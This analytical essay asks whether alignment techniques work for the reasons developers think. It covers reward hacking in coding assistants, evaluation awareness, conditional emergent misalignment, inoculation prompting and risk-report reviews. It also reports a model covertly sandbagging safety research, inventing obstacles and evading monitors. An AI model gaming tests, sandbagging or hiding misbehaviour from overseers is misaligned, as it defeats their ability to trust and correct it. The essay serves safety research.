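An engineer who is wrong about why μP works still finds out quickly when it fails, because the large model's loss is too high. Engineers also believed a false explanation of batch normalization for years, but this did little damage because they could measure the accuracy of every new network. But in some of the most important cases, developers can't measure whether an alignment technique has failed. For example, they can count a model's lies only when they can check what it says.

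The argument for caring about why a technique works runs as follows.

1. Developers test an alignment technique on the models they have, in settings where they can see it fail.
2. They will also rely on it for stronger models, and in settings where failures are hard to see.
3. A good test result is a reason to expect success in a new setting only if there is reason to think that whatever produced it is still at work there.
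4. Developers who are wrong about what produced it cannot work out where it is still at work.
5. So a wrong explanation gives false confidence, mainly in the places where no test will correct it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff tried out a model trained for long-running tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model.

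A rationalization is worse than admitting ignorance, because a developer with a wrong explanation knows no more than one with no explanation and is less likely to be careful. A technique can keep working for a reason nobody thought of, as batch normalization did, but a developer can't plan on that.

### One clean record, two forecasts

Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant not to cheat by editing the tests its code has to pass. In 1,000 trial tasks, it never cheats. If it cheated on 0.3% of such tasks, the chance of seeing no cheating in 1,000 trials would be $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate on tasks like these is below 0.3%.

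On a broad explanation, training taught the assistant not to cheat. On a narrow one, training taught it not to cheat when a check would catch it. Every trial task had a check, so both explanations fit the record perfectly. Let $q$ be the share of tasks on which the assistant detects that nobody would notice, $r$ its rate of cheating on those tasks, and $f$ its rate on all the others. Then

$$\text{cheating rate} = (1 - q)\, f + q\, r.$$

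In the trials $q$ was zero. They measured $f$ and gave no information about $r$.

Suppose the next model is better at spotting gaps in the checks and finds one on 5% of its tasks. If the broad explanation is right, $r$ is no higher than $f$ and the cheating rate stays below 0.3%. If the narrow one is right, $r$ might be 40%, and the cheating rate would be at least 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. Over 100,000 tasks, the model would cheat fewer than 300 times under the broad explanation and at least 2,000 times under the narrow one. No check catches the additional cases, so the developer's record would not show them.

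More trials of the same kind won't help. Both explanations predict clean results, so a developer who gave the broad explanation an 80% chance and the narrow one 20% should still do so after a million clean trials. It would be better to vary the proposed cause. Researchers could tell the present assistant that a task won't be checked, then secretly check it. If the narrow explanation is right and the assistant cheats on 40% of these tasks, the chance of ten clean results in a row is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Ten clean results would therefore raise the probability of the broad explanation from 80% to more than 99.8%.

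All this assumes that the assistant believes the researchers. If it recognizes the trick, the narrow explanation predicts good behavior here too, so the ten trials are as uninformative as the million. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may be more common than the company believes.

### Trust without theory

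LeCun pointed out that people trusted machines long before anyone could explain them, and the same is true of medicines. Doctors recommended aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane's research in 1971 explained how it relieves pain. They were right to, because they had seen it work in many patients like their own. But children recovering from flu or chickenpox turned out to be different. Around 1980, doctors linked aspirin in these children to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness of the brain and liver. Doctors had not foreseen this from Vane's explanation of pain relief. They noticed it because the children became visibly ill. Medicine can do without theory to the extent that doctors keep watching and failures are visible, and the second condition isn't met when a model hides its failures.

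Engineering tests can also succeed for reasons that don't carry over to the product in use. De Havilland tested part of the fuselage of the Comet, the first jet airliner, and it withstood about 18,000 pressure cycles before it cracked. In 1954, two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,300 and 900 flights. Before the long test, engineers had loaded the same piece of fuselage to about twice the normal pressure. This had stretched the metal around the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the passenger aircraft. The test result was accurate for that piece, but it overstated how long the aircraft would last.

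Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote the critique of machine learning papers with Lipton, gave a better reason for optimism in *Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far* (2022). He cites adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a neural network gets them wrong. Researchers discovered the problem in 2013. They did not need a finished theory to expect it in new networks, and they kept finding it there even though methods of building and training networks had changed a great deal.

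Steinhardt is right that observations often carry over, and a trend across many models deserves much more trust than a clean record on one. If a technique's failure rate has fallen steadily through five generations of models, it will probably be low in the sixth. But Steinhardt also says that people have to think about which generalization is right and what could stop it from holding. In the coding example, the failure rate would have stayed at zero for as long as $q$ did, so the trend would have looked excellent until a model could find the gaps. Anthropic's report also lists the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Steinhardt's argument best supports observations that people can keep checking, such as the existence of adversarial examples, which anyone can find in a new network within minutes.

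Retesting every new model without explaining why a technique works is a sensible way to deal with failures that are visible and that people can recover from, and most everyday alignment problems are of this kind. A company that wants a polite chatbot needs complaints and retraining more than it needs a theory of politeness. OpenAI took roughly this approach with its long-running model. It turned the new failures into tests, retrained the model, added monitoring of whole runs, gave users more control and then restored limited access. Repeated testing is not enough if the failures stay hidden or if even the first one would be too harmful to accept. Developers also still have to decide what to test, and explanations can help them do that. The ten informative trials in the coding example came from somebody asking what else might explain the clean record.

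### Low risk because of limited capability

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It claimed, among other things, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all contexts without the company knowing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

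A simple product shows how an overall risk can be low without anyone knowing whether the models are aligned:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{dangerous goals}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{dangerous goals}).$$

If a model with dangerous goals would succeed only one time in 1,000, the risk is at most 0.1%, even if the model certainly has such goals. If a later model would succeed half the time, the risk could be anything from zero to 50%, and the earlier low figure does not help to narrow it down. (These numbers are invented to keep the sums easy.)

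The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had applied the test for rationalization to an earlier Anthropic document, the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model and its safety tests. If the model were deceptive, nostalgebraist asked, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?" Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but said little of this doubt came from the card's evidence.

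Limited capability is a respectable explanation. It answers Woodward's question about what would have been different, since a more capable model would be a greater risk, and people can measure capability. But the explanation stops applying as models improve. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) relied on two claims in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an earlier trial run of such a report. They were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They did not think these claims were enough, so they also examined the main ways the model could cause harm one by one. METR reviewed that report too and endorsed its estimate of the risk. A year later, METR's reviewers relied mainly on limited capability.

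It may be hard to tell when that support runs out. Anthropic also sets an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research, which could bring stronger models sooner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Oversight that depends on reading a model's written reasoning has a similar weakness. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

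Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their main finding is a judgment by informed outsiders, not an experimental result. It still matters that they accepted the verdict of low risk but rejected much of the reasoning for it. Anyone who assumed the next model was also low-risk because of alignment training would be relying on something the reviewers did not credit.

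### Emergent misalignment and personas

Developers now have a real case in which two explanations fit the same clean record. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

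Researchers at OpenAI offered an explanation the same year, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They proposed that a language model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, from its training text, and that training on narrow bad examples strengthens a bad persona that is already there. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for directions in the activations that had changed in the misaligned models. Adding or removing one direction, which they called a toxic persona, had the strongest effect on the misbehavior, and its activity predicted whether a model would misbehave. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples restored good behavior. This fits the persona account, since a model should need little training to return to a character it has already learned well.

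It is natural to conclude that the good examples removed the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by adding cues from the bad training data to the questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked questions about other things, such as how to make money quickly. In half of the trials, an instruction at the start told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a piece of Python text. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

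| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Standard questions | Same questions with the coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Diluting the bad data had kept the standard questions from detecting the misalignment. The same thing happened when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They also tried the repair itself by fine-tuning models on insecure code and then on good conversations. Even after 10,000 good conversations, models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt had a coding cue.

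Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models learn conditional personas, which appear only in contexts that resemble the bad examples. This keeps the idea of personas but drops the assumption that a model has one character at a time. The two versions lead to the same predictions for the standard questions, but to different ones when a customer happens to ask for output in a particular format, which a developer might never test.

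The conditional-persona account could be used to explain any result, since after a failure somebody can always find a cue to blame. Dubiński and colleagues avoided most of this danger by taking the cues from the training data. But the account does not yet define what counts as resemblance, and it leaves some results unexplained. On some questions, for instance, misalignment fell when the share of insecure code rose, by more than chance would explain. Dubiński and colleagues also describe their experiments as small and artificial.

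Other researchers explain the spread of misbehavior by the training process itself. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, mention a suggestion by Turner and colleagues that training may find a general habit to be a more stable solution than a narrow one. That solution might be a persona, so the two explanations are compatible. Tan and colleagues also report a result that is hard to explain by harmful examples. A model fine-tuned to express harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also became misaligned, while training on popular tastes did not have this effect. They suggest that the model picks up malign intent from the unpopular tastes. They may be right, but without an independent measure of perceived intent, the same explanation could be given for any dataset that causes misalignment.

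### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is an alignment technique that came with an explanation precise enough to test. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that asks for the behavior they want to prevent. They remove the instruction before people use the model, and the model then shows less of the behavior than if it had been trained without the instruction. Two groups published the idea in the same month.

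In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2, on programming answers that all cheated. Each answer passed the one test the model could see by writing the expected result into the program, and failed on anything else. Training on such answers normally teaches a model to cheat. Wichers and colleagues added instructions asking for code that works only on the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, presumably because it had still learned how to format code and follow instructions.

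Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising the behavior is. In one of their experiments, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. If the prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. For a simple illustration, let $p$ be the probability that the model already gives to answering in Spanish, and $z$ the score from which softmax computes it. The loss is $-\log p$, and its rate of change is

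$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1.$$

If the model would answer in Spanish 2% of the time, the rate is −0.98 and training pushes hard toward Spanish. Once the instruction raises this to 95%, the rate is −0.05 and the push is about a twentieth as strong. The push toward capitals stays strong because the instruction doesn't mention them.

If the explanation is right, instructions that draw out more of the behavior before training should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues measured how much each instruction they tried drew out the behavior and how well it protected against it. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together perfectly.

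| Unwanted behavior | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Toxic replies | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |
| Cheating on programming tests | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answers in mathematics | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Cheating on programming tests | Qwen 2 7B | none to measure |

The prediction could have failed, and it mostly held in four settings. But a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. Wichers and colleagues also included neutral and unrelated instructions when calculating it. These instructions neither draw out the behavior nor protect against it, so they would raise the correlation under any theory that requires the instruction to be relevant.

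The last row is a bigger problem than the paper acknowledges. None of the instructions made Qwen 2 cheat before training, so Wichers and colleagues say that their method of choosing instructions fails for this model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. But inoculation worked on Qwen 2, the model that ended up writing more correct programs. If an instruction protects by making cheating less surprising, one that draws out no cheating should give no protection. Similarly, a worked example of cheating drew out no cheating from Mixtral but still protected it well. Qwen 2 may have learned to follow the instruction early in training and only then begun to benefit. Researchers could check this by measuring how much cheating the instruction draws out after the first hundred steps.

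Other tests support the view that the meaning of the instruction matters. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, unrelated instructions, such as telling the model not to write in C#, did much worse than instructions that asked for cheating. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a successful instruction but left out the bad behavior, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. But tiny changes in wording can matter too. Telling Gemma to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was, and the explanation doesn't account for this difference.

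Tan and colleagues came closest to changing only the proposed cause. They first trained a model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of these names in the prompt. Neither name is inherently linked to language or capitals, so any protection had to come from what the model had just learned to expect. Both names had an effect in the predicted direction. Bob's was about as strong as a plain instruction about Spanish, but Alice's was clearly weaker. This is decent evidence that expectation is part of the cause but not all of it.

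For safety, it matters more what an inoculated model has learned. It may have learned hardly any of the bad behavior, or it may have learned the behavior and tied it to the instruction. In either case it would behave well on ordinary prompts. Misbehavior in response to the original instruction would not show which had happened, because that instruction drew out the behavior before training too. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions of a similar form, and some with the opposite meaning, also triggered misalignment. A model that had learned none of the behavior should not react to these. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that other prompts could bring inoculated behavior back, and they suggest that such models may show it only when a trigger is present.

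Both accounts are probably partly right. Lower surprise can explain why so little of the behavior reaches ordinary prompts, and what the model does learn stays attached to prompts that look like the instruction. A developer who believed only in lower surprise would test the finished model just on ordinary prompts, while one who knew about triggers would also test it on prompts that resemble the instruction.

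According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models. That training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts when they score well, while both 2025 papers studied only fine-tuning on fixed examples. When Dubiński and colleagues moved closer to the production setting by training on the model's own answers or including written reasoning, misalignment from triggers became rarer but did not disappear. Wichers and colleagues add that the protection may weaken with longer training, and that two of the six models they tested became more likely to misbehave on request.

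### Worse work without a known cause

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a failure that it could not fully explain. According to its *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles in some safety research, without disclosing it. OpenAI then gave the model matched programming tasks with different descriptions. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were described as work that would make models more capable, and about 10% when they were described as safety research. The company's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

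The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. Predicting Astra's behavior from Sol's record would have given the wrong answer, on a task that is important if developers want models to help make later models safe. Anthropic's risk report also cites experience with its earlier models as a reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. The Astra case shows that such a record can fail to hold for the next model, although doing worse work on some tasks is a much milder problem than severe hidden misalignment, and one company's models are weak evidence about another's.

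OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning and that the drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts. It did not find the exact cause. The doubts might cause the poor work, or something else that changed in training might cause both. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, were ethically awkward, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them.

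If the doubts are the cause, the gap should close on safety tasks with nothing objectionable in them, and inviting the model to refuse openly should help. If the model is reacting to the words "safety research", the gap should remain on harmless tasks with that label. A developer could train the gap away on the known tasks without learning which explanation is true, because the improved results would fit both. OpenAI's admission that it doesn't know the cause is more useful than a plausible story, because other people then know what to test.

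### What developers could state in advance

Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for an "affirmative case" once its models reached a certain level of capability. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, this would identify the main risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them, with evidence on capabilities, alignment and safeguards. For every technique that such a case relies on, a developer could also write down why it is supposed to work, what result would show that it doesn't work for that reason, and where the explanation is supposed to hold. For inoculation prompting, the entry might read:

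- *Claimed cause*: the instruction makes the unwanted behavior expected, so training strengthens it less.
- *Refuting result*: instructions that draw out none of the behavior, before or during training, protect as well as those that draw out a lot.
- *Scope*: fine-tuning on fixed examples, for the models and lengths of training tested, and for prompts that do not resemble the instruction.

If this entry had been recorded, the Qwen 2 result would have been a reason to doubt the explanation as well as a failure of the method for choosing instructions. A developer could also have seen from the entry's scope that reinforcement learning needed separate tests.

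The date on the entry matters because all three parts are easy to change later. After the experiments with cues, someone can add that the technique was never meant to cover prompts that resemble the training data. That may be a fair correction, as rewinding was for the lottery ticket hypothesis, but some customers will have relied on the technique before anyone stated the exception.

If a test is published in advance, developers may train their models to pass it, and its text may end up in the data that future models learn from, which would help them recognize it. A developer could instead publish the claimed cause and the scope, and let an outside evaluator write the exact test after training ends. The evaluator would need more access than METR's reviewers had in October, and no developer should be able to veto the result.

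Stating the scope also settles in advance when an old record stops counting as evidence. If a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't find the gaps in its checks, the developer has to measure that ability in the next model before relying on the last one's record. If the next model can find the gaps, the thousand clean trials don't apply to it, and the developer needs a new reason to trust it.
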